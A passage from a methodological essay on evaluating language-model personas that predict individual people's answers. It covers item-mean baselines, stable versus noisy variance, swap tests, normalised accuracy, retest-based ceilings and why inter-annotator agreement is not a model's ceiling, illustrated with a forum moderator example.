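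Cronbach's rule helps explain how a model with some information about individuals can do worse than one with none. For the best version of the mega-study's twins, the correlation across people averaged 0.23, so the twins' answers should have had about 23% of the human spread. Ahn and colleagues report 63% for the median item. Even with perfect item means, such predictions would have a squared error of 1 + 0.63² − 2 × 0.23 × 0.63 = 1.11 times the variance of the human answers, compared with 1 for the item-mean baseline. This calculation is rough because it uses averages over many items and the accuracy score is based on absolute errors. The twins' item means were also off, by 8.6 points on a 0-to-100 scale.

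The comparison is unequal because the baseline needs other people's answers to the question being predicted, and most of these language models had none. If nobody has answered a question yet, there is no item mean, and a twin may be the only option. But the comparison does show that a predictor can reach an accuracy of about 76 on such data without any information about the individual. Hardly anyone had checked this. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on language models as stand-ins for people. Of the 52 empirical papers in favour of the practice, only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, and none of the six reported an item-mean baseline.

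A weaker check is to run the same language model without the personal information. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, 2026) did this with a long-running Dutch survey panel, using people's answers from before 2023 to predict their later ones. In one of their two tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers exactly when given only the question. Adding 34 background facts about the person raised this to 50.7%, adding a summary of their earlier answers raised it to 52.1%, and adding the most closely related earlier answers in full raised it to 53.1%.

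Part of this gain could still come from knowledge of people in general. A model with only the question has to guess what a typical respondent would answer, and facts about Dutch respondents may improve that guess. The predictions were most accurate on questions where people's answers varied little and for people with common patterns of answers, and guessing the typical answer would also do well in those cases.

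### What repeated answers add

A low correlation with people's deviations may mean that the model is missing something stable about each person, or that the deviations are largely noise, meaning changes from one occasion to the next that no model could predict. A single answer isn't enough to tell which, because if someone answers 20 points above the item mean, all 20 points could reflect a settled view, or the person could have been in an unusual mood.

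Asking again makes it possible to estimate the two parts over many people. Write a person's deviation on the first occasion as s + e₁ and on the second as s + e₂, where s is the stable part and the e's are noise. If the noise on one occasion is unrelated to s and to the noise on the other, then

Cov(s + e₁, s + e₂) = Var(s)

because only the stable part occurs in both. With equal noise on the two occasions, the correlation between first and second deviations is the share of their variance that is stable.

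Toubia and colleagues repeated some of their questions after a median of about four weeks. On the 49 repeated items that Ahn and colleagues could use, deviations in the two rounds had a correlation of 0.612, so 61.2% of their variance was stable over that period and 38.8% was noise. The language model's squared correlation of 5.28% is about a twelfth of the stable share, so most of the variance it missed was stable and could have been predicted.

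The stable part has two components. The person signal is the stable part of someone's average deviation across all items, such as a tendency to give high ratings. The person-by-item signal is the stable part of their deviation on a particular item beyond that tendency. Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who likes jazz more than most people do but likes cilantro less. For the moderator, the person signal would be her general strictness, and the person-by-item signal would include extra strictness toward jokes about someone's appearance.

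Repeated answers allow this division too. A general tendency makes a person's deviations on different items resemble each other, even when the answers come from different occasions. The person-by-item signal adds a further resemblance between two answers to the same item. Ahn and colleagues estimated all the parts together with a standard statistical model for dividing up variance, and found the following shares:

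| Part of a deviation | Share of variance | Recovered by the language model | Recovered by the person's earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
| Noise | 38.8% | | |

The deviations contain about 8.5 times as much person-by-item signal as person signal, but the language model recovered only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. The last column shows predictions of each person's answers on the second occasion from their answers on the first, which the language model never had. These predictions recover 58% of the person-by-item signal, close to the most that one noisy answer could recover. With 54.8 parts of signal and about 37.5 parts of noise specific to the item and occasion, that limit is 54.8/(54.8 + 37.5), or 59%.

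The ratio of 8.5 depends on the questions. The 49 items cover unrelated topics, so a person's average across them means little. On ten items about the participant's own support for government policies, the person signal makes up 18.9% of the variance in deviations, compared with 2.6% on the 29 items outside that task. A moderator makes the same kind of decision every time, so general strictness could well account for more of her stable deviation than it does for these participants.

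Participants in the mega-study answered each question only once, so Ahn and colleagues assumed that 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable, as in the other survey. They estimated that the twins recovered 9.0% of the person-by-item signal. If only 40% of the variance were stable, the twins would have recovered about 16% of the signal, which is still a small part.

### Richer personas, fine-tuning and ridge regression

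More information about the person improves the predictions, but from a very low starting point. With GPT-4.1 in the mega-study, the squared correlation of deviations was 0.10% with no personal information, 2.19% with demographic facts and 4.44% with the full record of earlier answers. Demographic facts alone supplied most of the person-by-item signal that the model recovered, at 3.11 percentage points of the variance in deviations compared with 4.31 for the full record. None of the other 22 combinations of model, prompt and setting exceeded 4.44%. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model among them, reached 2.81%.

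Fine-tuning on people's answers made the predictions more varied without making them more accurate about individuals. After Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the person-by-item signal the model recovered fell from 4.31 points to 1.71. In the survey by Toubia and colleagues, that signal fell from 5.67 to 0.52. Both fine-tuned models also became worse at predicting which items get high answers. By Cronbach's rule, predictions that tell people apart less well should vary less to reduce error, although a researcher who wants a realistic range of answers might prefer the wider spread.

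The collection of social science experiments shows that testing a fine-tuned model on its training data can overstate how well it predicts. One fine-tuned model reached a squared correlation of 7.57% on the 170 studies in its training data but only 0.73% on the 40 held-out studies. GPT-4o-mini, which had no training on any of these studies, reached 1.77% on the held-out ones. Better fine-tuning might still help, since Ahn and colleagues tested models that others had released, and the one from the mega-study followed instructions less well after training.

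A persona can help recover the person-by-item signal only if it contains something relevant to the item. On the ten policy items, the language model recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points of person-by-item signal. On the 29 other items, it recovered only 0.4 of 49.7 points. Similarly, in the election survey, GPT-3's predictions accounted for about 21% of the variance in ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 5% in political interest and almost none in patriotism. Much of what these models capture about individuals therefore seems to be political, perhaps because demographics and political opinions are closely linked in American data.

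The models may also have failed to use relevant information that they had. Ahn and colleagues examined this with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that pulls each feature's weight towards zero unless the data strongly support it. Its predictions therefore stay close to the average when the evidence about individuals is weak, as Cronbach advised. The researchers trained it on the same personal records the twins had, together with other participants' answers to the target item. Its squared correlation was 9.00% in the mega-study and 15.35% in the survey by Toubia and colleagues, two to three times the language models' figures.

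So the records contain considerably more information about individuals than the language models extracted. The regression, like XGBoost in the mega-study, had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the target item, but even it recovered only about a quarter of the stable variance. This advantage suggests that where many moderators on a forum have ruled on the same comments, their rulings should be used to learn which features of a moderator's record predict that moderator's rulings.

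### The swap test

A researcher can test whether a model's predictions reflect one person in particular by also scoring them against other people's judgements. For the moderator, this means comparing the predictions made for her with her colleagues' verdicts on the same comments. If the predictions match 75% of her verdicts and 74% of her colleagues', almost all of the agreement comes from standards she shares with them. If they match 75% of hers but only 60% of her colleagues', the model has captured something that distinguishes her from them.

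Ahn and colleagues ran this test on the mega-study. Within each study, they reassigned every participant's predictions to another participant, kept the human answers fixed, and recalculated the squared correlation of deviations, repeating this 10,000 times. The figure was 4.44% when predictions were matched to the correct participants. Across the reassignments, it averaged 0.002% and never exceeded 0.036%. The twins therefore contain information specific to the people they represent, but comparison with the item-mean baseline shows that this information contributes little to accuracy.

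Like the shuffling that Wang and colleagues describe, a swap preserves item averages, so it does not affect elevation or stereotype accuracy. Ordinary accuracy can therefore stay high after a swap, and the size of the drop is more informative than the remaining score. A score computed on deviations should fall to about zero whenever the predictions are for the wrong people. Such a fall is strong evidence that individual information exists, but even a weak model can produce it if the sample is large.

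The test also doesn't separate knowledge of the person from knowledge of people like her. If a twin is built only from the fact that someone is a 60-year-old Republican, swapping its answers with those of a 25-year-old Democrat's twin will still lower the score. A stricter version would swap predictions only between people with the same demographic profile. The gap between 2.19% with demographic facts and 4.44% with the full record gives a rough idea of how much of that drop would remain.

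In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini the profiles of 14,000 respondents to a European survey and had the models answer 15 attitude questions as each person. They also estimated the typical answer of people with each profile. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answers, but only at 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual answers of the people described. Always predicting the typical answer would have done better than either model, because people's own answers correlated at 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile.

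The models' answers also varied too much with the profiles. A person's profile accounted for 19.2% of the variance in human answers. On the same scale, it produced 2.4 times as much variance in GPT-5-mini's answers and 3.2 times as much in Gemini's. Under Cronbach's rule, the best amount is 19.2% for a predictor that gives exactly the typical answer for every profile, and less for a less accurate predictor.

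In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found the same fault in how models relate political party to opinions in three American surveys. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in the models' answers as in people's. The models' opinions on unrelated issues were also 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. Someone checking a twin of a party supporter could easily mistake this consistency for accuracy, but real supporters disagree with their party more often.

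### Limits of these estimates

Most of the figures come from survey answers on ordered scales with fixed ends. Ahn and colleagues excluded choices between unordered categories, questions with a correct answer and open numerical estimates, which reduced the survey by Toubia and colleagues from 126 items to 49. The choice of items affects the result, since the language model's squared correlation was 14.30% on 16 items with five-point scales and 0.94% on ten items with scales from 0 to 100, though the topics also differed. A figure of about 5% therefore doesn't show how well a model would predict one moderator's decisions.

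The models were mostly general language models that received a description of the person in a prompt, and none is among the strongest available now. The descriptions rarely included the person's judgements of similar cases. The moderator's model has 240 such judgements, and her past rulings on insults probably predict her next ruling on an insult better than a personality questionnaire would. The results of Jia and colleagues also suggest this, but their gain from adding related answers was only one percentage point.

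Both the item-mean baseline and the deviations require other people's judgements of the same cases. If each comment on the forum goes to only one moderator, the researcher cannot calculate the moderators' average ruling. One remedy is to have several colleagues judge the 60 held-out comments. Another is to train a second model on all the moderators' past decisions, without identifying who made them, and test whether the moderator's own model predicts her verdicts better than the second model does.

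## The person's own consistency as a limit on agreement

A model that predicts the moderator's verdicts has to match decisions that she herself would not always repeat. Suppose she judges the 60 held-out comments again a month later, without seeing her earlier decisions, and gives the same verdict on 48 of them, a self-agreement of 80%. The model's 45 matches are only three fewer than her own, so its performance looks somewhat better than it does against a perfect score of 60.

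Researchers often report a model's agreement with a person relative to that person's self-agreement. This is fairer than comparing the model's agreement with 100%, but it makes weak predictors look better than they are, and a model can score higher than the person's self-agreement.

### Normalised accuracy

The usual calculation is a simple division:

normalised accuracy = (model's agreement with the person) / (person's self-agreement)

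For the moderator, this ratio is 75/80, or 94%. At 100%, the model's predictions would match her first verdicts as often as her own second verdicts do.

Dividing a model's agreement with a person by that person's self-agreement helps most in comparisons between people. Suppose a model matches 68% of each of two moderators' verdicts. If one moderator repeats 95% of her own verdicts and the other repeats 70%, the model has missed more about the first. In the interview study by Park and colleagues, the accuracy of the best prompted simulations differed by 5.2 percentage points between the political groups they predicted best and worst. Self-agreement also differed by 5.2 points between political groups, so the gap in accuracy may reflect how consistently people answered rather than how well the model represented them.

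But dividing by the person's own consistency doesn't remove the agreement a model can get without knowing the person. The moderator kept 42 of the 60 comments, so always predicting "keep" scores 70%, or 87.5% after division. In the study by Toubia and colleagues, participants scored 81.7% against their own earlier answers. Dividing by that figure raises the twins' score from 71.7% to 88%, and the score for random guessing from 59.2% to 72%.

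### Two-hour interviews and a retest after two weeks

Park and colleagues had their 1,052 participants complete the General Social Survey after the interview and again two weeks later. On the 150 questions that count towards the score, people gave the same answer both times in 79.5% of cases. The table compares this rate with how often various predictors matched the first answer, using figures from the November 2026 version of the study.

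| What the predictions used | Agreement | Divided by 79.5% | Share of the way from the most common answer to self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
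| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The demographic simulation used only a person's political ideology, party, race, gender and age, and its normalised accuracy is 76%. Giving everybody the most common answer gets 75%. The last column rescales accuracy so that this baseline is zero. On that scale, the demographic simulation scores close to zero and the interview simulation gets halfway to the maximum, so the interview improves prediction much more than the step from 76% to 87% suggests.

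Park and colleagues' own normalised figures are slightly higher in places, at 0.77 for demographics and 0.88 for interviews, apparently because they calculate each person's ratio separately and then average the ratios. Inconsistent people raise this average. If a model matches 70% of the answers from a person with 90% self-agreement, and 60% of the answers from a person with 60% self-agreement, the average of the two ratios is 89%, while dividing the average agreement by the average self-agreement gives 87%.

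The 2024 version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. Toubia and colleagues describe the simulations as replicating participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants did themselves two weeks later. This is a normalised accuracy, not the share of answers the simulations got right. Those simulations used the interviews and OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the latest version, the GPT-4o simulations match 65.6% of answers, for a normalised accuracy of 0.83, and those built with Claude Opus 5.5 reach 0.88.

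The small fall from 0.85 to 0.83 probably comes mostly from dropping the 27 questions that also appear in the interview. With Opus 5.5, putting them back raises the interview simulations' accuracy from 69.4% to 72.4%. It is more useful to compare the old headline figure with the normalised accuracy of GPT-4o simulations built from demographic facts, which is 0.71. Park and colleagues had committed in advance to reporting normalised accuracy, but they now lead with raw accuracy and give self-agreement beside it, which makes the figures easier to interpret.

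### Why a model can match a person better than the person does

A normalised accuracy of 100% looks like the maximum, but a good enough model can exceed it. Suppose that whenever the moderator sees a certain comment, she gives her usual verdict with probability p, where p is at least one half, and that what she does on one occasion has no influence on the next. Two of her verdicts match if both are the usual one or both are the unusual one, so

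self-agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If a person gives her usual verdict on a case with probability p, a model that always predicts that verdict is right with probability p. No predictor can do better without some clue to how she will judge that day. If p is 0.9, the model scores 0.90, while her agreement with herself on a retest is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The model scores higher because it always predicts her usual verdict, whereas in a retest either of her two verdicts may be the unusual one.

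| Chance of the usual verdict | Self-agreement | Ceiling | Normalised accuracy at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 115% |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 121% |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 118% |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 110% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A perfect imitation of the moderator would also give the unusual verdict one time in ten, at random. It would match her only 82% of the time, which is a normalised accuracy of 100%. A model that always gave her usual verdict would imitate her less faithfully but predict her verdicts better, matching her 90% of the time.

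The Opus 5.5 simulations answer more consistently than the people they simulate. When Park and colleagues ran the interview version twice for 200 participants, it repeated 96% of its survey answers, while the participants repeated 80% of theirs. GPT-4o repeated 79% in a similar test with 100 participants. Noise in a model's answers lowers agreement just as noise in a person's does. After correction for both, the two models' answers correlated about equally well with participants' answers, at 0.65 for GPT-4o and 0.66 for Opus 5.5 on questions with ordered options, and at 0.71 and 0.70 on yes-or-no questions. Much of Opus 5.5's lead of nearly four points in accuracy may therefore come from steadier answers, with little improvement in what it infers about people.

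In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulated annotators to show that a model trained on noisy labels can agree with the annotators more than they agree with each other. Each item had a single feature, x, and an annotator labelled it positive with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Two annotators following this rule each labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A logistic regression fitted to the training labels then predicted the test labels. Over 100 repetitions, the average kappa was about 0.16 between the two annotators and about 0.35 between the regression and the annotators.

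Because both simulated annotators follow the same rule, they could equally be one person labelling the test items twice, as Richie and colleagues point out. The regression had the advantage that it could average out the noise over 1,000 labels and had the only feature that influenced them. In a second set of simulations, the labels also depended on a feature that the model lacked. A model that lacks enough of the information that influences the labels again falls below the annotators' consistency.

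Real models usually lack a lot of information about a person, so their agreement with that person's answers rarely exceeds the person's self-agreement, though it sometimes does on single questions. GPT-4o's interview simulations matched 83% of people's first answers about whether they have a supervisor at work, which is 1.05 times the participants' self-agreement on that question. An interview often makes clear what someone does for a living, and the simulations avoid the errors participants can make by misreading the question or clicking the wrong option.

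### The ceiling over many cases

People are more consistent on some cases than on others, which is why an average self-agreement does not determine the ceiling. It does set limits on it. For each yes-or-no case, let d = 2p − 1, so that d is 0 if the moderator in effect tosses a coin and 1 if she never wavers. Then p = (1 + d)/2, and the two formulas become

self-agreement on the case = (1 + d²)/2

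ceiling on the case = (1 + d)/2

If her average self-agreement over all cases is a, then the average of d² is 2a − 1. The overall ceiling is (1 + the average of d)/2, so it depends on how large the average of d can be for that value of a.

The lower limit follows because d lies between 0 and 1, so it is never smaller than d². The average of d is therefore at least 2a − 1, and the ceiling is at least a. The ceiling equals a only if every d is 0 or 1, meaning that she is perfectly consistent on some comments and equally likely to give either answer on the rest.

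The upper limit follows from the fact that the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. The average of d is therefore at most √(2a − 1), and

a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

The ceiling reaches the upper limit only if d is the same for every case, meaning she is equally consistent on all of them.

The same self-agreement of 0.82 can go with different ceilings on a model's agreement with the moderator. If she gives her usual verdict 90% of the time on every comment, the ceiling is 0.90. If she always gives the same verdict on 64% of the comments and is equally likely to give either verdict on the other 36%, she repeats 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82 of her verdicts, and the ceiling is also 0.82. Most people probably fall somewhere between, with many clear cases and others that are doubtful to varying degrees.

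The moderator's measured self-agreement of 80% puts the ceiling between 80% and 89%. Always predicting "keep" gets 70% and her model gets 75%, so the model has achieved between a quarter and a half of the improvement that a perfect predictor could make over always predicting "keep". The simulation by Richie and colleagues also fits these limits. Its labels were about evenly split between positive and negative, so the two kappas correspond to agreement of 58% and about 68%, and the second figure is below the upper limit of 70% for a self-agreement of 58%.

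Many General Social Survey questions have more than two options, which changes the upper limit. Self-agreement on such a question is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the options. The best predictor's score is the probability of the most likely option, and the sum is at least the square of that score. By the same rule about averages and squares, the upper limit is √a, while the lower limit is still a.

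Park and colleagues measured a self-consistency of 79.5%, which puts the ceiling somewhere between 79.5% and 89.2%. Their combined interview and survey simulations, at 72.8%, reached between 82% and 92% of the ceiling, and the fine-tuned model reached between 84% and 95%. Normalised accuracy is the highest value in each range. If the ceiling is 89.2%, the combined simulations covered 45% of the distance between the accuracy of predicting the most common answer and the ceiling, compared with 67% if the ceiling is 79.5%.

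### The ceiling for a correlation

With correlations, a retest gives the ceiling directly instead of a range. Write an answer as s + e again, the stable part plus noise. The stable share of the variance, Var(s)/Var(s + e), which the retest correlation estimates, is called reliability, or R. The best possible predictor knows s exactly. Its correlation with a single answer is

Var(s) / √(Var(s) × Var(s + e)) = √R

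The square root and the gap between 0.82 and 0.90 both arise because comparing two answers includes noise from both, while comparing an answer with s includes noise only from that answer. Ahn and colleagues estimated a stable share of 61.2%, so a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of √0.612, or about 0.78. The language model they tested reached about 0.23.

Dividing a model's correlation by R therefore overstates how close it is to the ceiling, just as normalised accuracy can. Psychologists use Spearman's correction, which divides by the square root of the product of the person's reliability and the model's. On questions with ordered options, the combined simulations of Park and colleagues correlated at 0.64 with participants' answers, and the participants' two sets of answers correlated at 0.76. Dividing 0.64 by √0.76 gives 0.73, or 0.74 after allowing for the slight variation between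 runs of the model. Dividing by 0.76 would have given 0.84. These correlations are between the continuous opinions that a statistical model assumes lie behind the ordered answers, so they are not directly comparable with ordinary correlations.

The correction can also test whether people's inconsistency explains poor predictions. Participants played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of $5 to share with a stranger, and their choices in a game correlated at only 0.44 on average with their choices in the same game two weeks later. That reliability allows predictions to correlate with choices at up to √0.44 = 0.66. The interview simulations reached 0.11, or 0.19 after correction, so they missed most of what was stable about how people played.

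### What can distort a retest

All these calculations need an estimate of how a person would answer if they judged the case afresh, and a retest gives only an approximation. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it without reconsidering the case, which raises self-agreement even though their view is no more stable.

Park and colleagues checked for real change between test and retest by comparing their results with earlier estimates by Hout and Hastings, which came from people the General Social Survey had questioned three times at two-year intervals. Three rounds let researchers separate noise from real change, because noise weakens the correlation between any two rounds equally, while change weakens it more for rounds further apart. On the 131 questions in both studies, the two-week correlation averaged 0.81 and the estimated reliability 0.73. Real change during the two weeks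 would have made the correlation lower than the reliability. To explain why it was higher, Park and colleagues suggest that participants remembered some answers, or that people answer more consistently when they fill in the survey themselves online.

They conclude that their retest is, if anything, a demanding benchmark for the simulations. That does not quite follow, because a retest can be inflated by memory and still fall below the highest correlation a predictor could reach. If reliability is 0.73, a predictor that captured everyone's stable views exactly would correlate at about √0.73 = 0.85 with a single answer, which is above the retest's 0.81.

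A longer interval gives people more time to forget their answers, but also more time to change their minds. A change of mind lowers self-agreement but isn't noise, and whether a model should match the earlier or the later view is a separate question. Toubia and colleagues repeated questions from three earlier rounds in a single final round, which opened 27 days after the first round but only 14 days after the third, so their self-agreement figure mixes different intervals. They assigned each person to the same version of every experiment both times so that a change in wording wouldn't be mistaken for a change in the person.

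Real changes in people's views over the two weeks seem to have had little effect on the comparison between people and simulations. Park and colleagues sorted 121 questions by how much people's views on them shift over two years, again using Hout and Hastings's estimates. Self-agreement was 74.6% on the least stable third and 81.7% on the most stable third. The combined simulations were also more accurate on the most stable third, and their accuracy relative to self-agreement showed no trend with question stability.

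The ceiling also assumes that the model has no information specific to the day of testing. This assumption can fail if the model's information comes from the same session as the answers it has to predict, because a participant who was gloomy or inattentive that day may have answered both sets of questions accordingly. When Park and colleagues scored the simulations against the second round of answers instead of the first, accuracy fell by 0.1 points for simulations based on demographic facts, 0.9 for the interview, 1.6 for survey answers and 2.1 for the combination. Some of this may be real change within two weeks, but the pattern would also be expected if the simulations reflected passing moods and habits along with lasting views. The later round is therefore the better test of how well a model predicts future answers.

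A person's answers can agree more closely within one round than across two, as one question that the study later dropped shows. Participants were asked in both the interview and the survey whether their mother worked for pay while they were growing up. GPT-4o's interview simulations matched 97% of the survey answers, while participants' own answers two weeks later matched only about 92%.

Retests also leave out people who do not come back. About 28% of the people Park and colleagues recontacted did not complete the second round. Simulations of these people were about four points less accurate, whether built from demographic facts or from the combined records. These people had also done worse on questions checking that they understood the economic games. If they were less attentive, their self-agreement would probably have been lower too, which would make 79.5% too high an estimate for everyone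 originally recruited.

The main difficulty with a single person is having too few repeated judgements. The moderator gave the same verdict again in 48 of 60 cases, or 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 90%. Combined with the limits derived above, this puts the ceiling anywhere from 70% to 95%. That range gives little indication of whether a model that scores 75% has room to improve. Park and colleagues' average is precise because it covers 150 questions and more than a thousand people, but it does not estimate any one participant's consistency.

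Ratios for individuals are especially unstable. For personality traits, the combined simulations had an average correlation of 0.86 and the participants' retest had one of 0.95. Dividing the first average by the second gives 0.91, but averaging the individual ratios gave 1.00. Park and colleagues could not calculate ratios for the size of errors on numerical answers, because some people repeated their answers exactly, which would have meant dividing by zero.

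Judging each comment more than twice can narrow the range for the ceiling, but the match rate for three verdicts doesn't distinguish the two earlier examples with a self-agreement of 0.82. In both, all three verdicts would match on 73% of comments. With four verdicts, the match rate would be 65.6% if she is equally consistent on every comment and 68.5% if she tosses a coin on some. A researcher would need thousands of comments to detect that difference reliably.

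Extra verdicts are more useful for reducing noise in the verdicts the model has to predict. If the moderator gives her usual verdict 90% of the time, the majority of three verdicts matches it 97% of the time, so a model scored against the majority could reach 97% agreement instead of 90%. Collecting three verdicts on each of the 60 held-out comments takes 180 judgements, and the gain disappears if she remembers her first decisions.

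## What disagreement between people does and does not limit

A model can agree with a person more often than another person does. If two moderators agree on only 55% of comments, even a model that knows nothing about individuals can agree with either of them more often than that, and a personalised model can exceed 55% by much more. Researchers nevertheless often treat inter-annotator agreement, which is how often two different people give the same answer to the same case, as a model's ceiling. They do so because few projects ask anyone to judge the same cases twice, but many collect several people's judgements of each case.

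### Where the claim came from

Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) made the claim their main hypothesis in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*. Their annotators labelled over 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages as negative, neutral or positive. About 15% of the tweets were labelled twice, either by the same person or by two different people, so the researchers could measure self-agreement and inter-annotator agreement separately. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. In the version they chose, confusing negative with positive counts as a larger error than confusing either with neutral.

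| Tweets | Agreement between annotators | Classifier's best agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.613 | 0.516 |
| Polish | 0.571 | 0.536 |
| Slovenian | 0.485 | 0.459 |
| Bulgarian | 0.367 | 0.378 |

Agreement between annotators looked like a ceiling for the Polish and Slovenian classifiers, whose scores levelled off just below it as their training sets grew. The Bulgarian classifier slightly exceeded its annotators' agreement, and the classifiers for German tweets and for tweets about Dow Jones stocks also exceeded theirs. Mozetič and colleagues argue that agreement below 0.4 is a poor guide to how hard a task is. That would explain the Bulgarian and German results, where agreement was below 0.4, but not the result for stocks, where annotators agreed at 0.438, though few of those tweets had two labels.

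The German and Croatian tweets illustrate why agreement between people is the wrong limit for a model of one person. Two people labelled over 90% of the German tweets. Their self-agreement was 0.590 and 0.760, but agreement between the German annotators was only 0.344. One person labelled all the Croatian tweets, with a self-agreement of 0.781, and a classifier trained on those labels reached 0.590. With only one annotator, there was no inter-annotator agreement, and the relevant limit was that person's self-agreement.

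The claim that disagreement between people limits a system's performance is older than this study. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quote six papers that state it, some by prominent researchers. Neither they nor a professional literature search service could find a source that established it. Two of the six statements are more cautious, saying that disagreement limits how well researchers can measure a system's performance rather than the performance itself.

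### Systems above the supposed limit

Boguslav and Cohen also looked for counterexamples and found 20 systems in six papers that scored higher than the annotators' agreement with each other. The median agreement between annotators was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836. Because they searched for exceptions, their results do not show how common exceptions are.

Some of the comparisons are also uneven. Most of the papers scored systems with F1, which combines the share of a system's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. F1 and kappa are directly comparable only when chance agreement is close to zero. One paper is about detecting lies in recordings of trials, which people do only slightly better than chance. The correct label is whether the speaker lied, so disagreement between annotators doesn't limit how accurate a system can be.

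The simulations by Richie and colleagues avoid these problems by using the same measure throughout. The researchers started with a simple case in which two annotators follow the same rule, and the model came out ahead. They then gave the annotators different thresholds for a positive label, varied how consistently they answered, and let a second feature, which the model lacked, influence their labels. They tested every combination, once with a model that always gave its best guess and once with a model whose predictions included random noise.

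The model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other in 46 of the 54 settings. It agreed less in the other eight, and only when it lacked the second feature. In seven of those eight, its predictions were also noisy. In the eighth, the missing feature had its greatest influence, and the annotators were very consistent and used the same threshold. The model's lead was larger when the annotators used different thresholds, because it trained on labels from both and learned a threshold between theirs, which was closer to each annotator's threshold than the two were to each other.

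The same thing happens with real annotators. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI grader scored 168 images. Agreement was measured with a version of kappa that treats near misses as smaller errors. It averaged 0.53 between pairs of people and was between 0.53 and 0.58 between the grader and each person. The grader's agreement with the majority verdict of the four people was higher, at 0.73. The four differed widely in strictness, so a grader of middling strictness would have had the advantage that Richie and colleagues describe.

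Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, tested an automatic scorer on 130 recordings of English learners, each rated for fluency by about 80 trained raters. Its scores correlated at 0.82 with the raters' average. Single raters correlated at 0.62 with that average and at 0.39 with each other. The average is easier to predict than one person's ratings because it contains little of any one rater's noise or personal taste. If the scorer's errors are unrelated to the raters' individual tastes, its correlation with a single rater would be roughly 0.82 × 0.62 = 0.51.

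None of these models had any information about which annotator it was predicting. A model that agrees with people more than they agree with each other may therefore have learned nothing about any of them as individuals.

### Four levels of agreement on one comment

Suppose 70% of a forum's moderators hold the settled view that a certain comment should be removed, and 30% that it should stay. Each moderator gives the answer that matches their settled view 90% of the time, so a randomly chosen moderator answers "remove" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

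| Comparison | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two different moderators | 0.66² + 0.34² | 55% |
| The majority's answer and a random moderator | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 | 66% |
| A moderator and the same moderator later | 0.9² + 0.1² | 82% |
| The best personalised predictor and its moderator | 0.9 | 90% |

Always predicting "remove" requires no knowledge of the individual moderator, yet it is right 66% of the time, 11 points above the supposed ceiling of 55%. That average combines moderators who favour removal, for whom it is right 90% of the time, with the others, for whom it is right 10% of the time. Predicting each moderator's settled view is right 90% of the time for every moderator.

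In other cases too, the majority's answer matches a random person at least as often as two people match each other. If a share p of people give the more common answer to a yes-or-no case, that answer matches a random person with probability p, while two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never more than p. A model that predicted the more common answer in every case would therefore score at least as high as inter-annotator agreement. A model that scores lower is not yet predicting that answer reliably, so it could still learn more about the cases or about people in general.

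Disagreement between people limits a predictor that gives the same answer for everyone. Its ceiling is the share of people who give the most common answer, averaged across cases. For yes-or-no cases, this ceiling lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2, where a is the agreement between people. These bounds follow from the same algebra that gives a person's ceiling from their self-agreement.

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, found this ceiling hard to estimate from real labels. For a dataset of texts sorted into seven emotional categories, one method estimated the lowest achievable error rate at 26% and another at 39%. The dataset has only about 3.4 annotators per text, too few to measure disagreement on any one text. In the example, three moderators would agree unanimously about the comment a third of the time, which would make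 it look uncontroversial.

Inoshita's firmest conclusion is that at least about 33% of one representative classifier's errors were unavoidable for a model that has the text but no information about who is labelling it. A personalised predictor might avoid some of those errors. In the example, knowing the moderator lowers the minimum error rate from 34% to 10%.

### Separating settled disagreement from noise

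The example starts from people's settled views, but a researcher has only the answers they gave. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) developed a way to estimate the settled views from those answers. They define a person's primary label as the label that person would give most often if they labelled the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers. The flip rate, f, is the chance that any one label differs from the primary label.

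If people contradict themselves on a share r of repeated items, then r = 2f(1 − f), which gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

In the example, moderators contradict themselves 18% of the time, so f is 10%. The share of people whose primary label is "remove" is then

(p − f) / (1 − 2f) = (0.66 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.70

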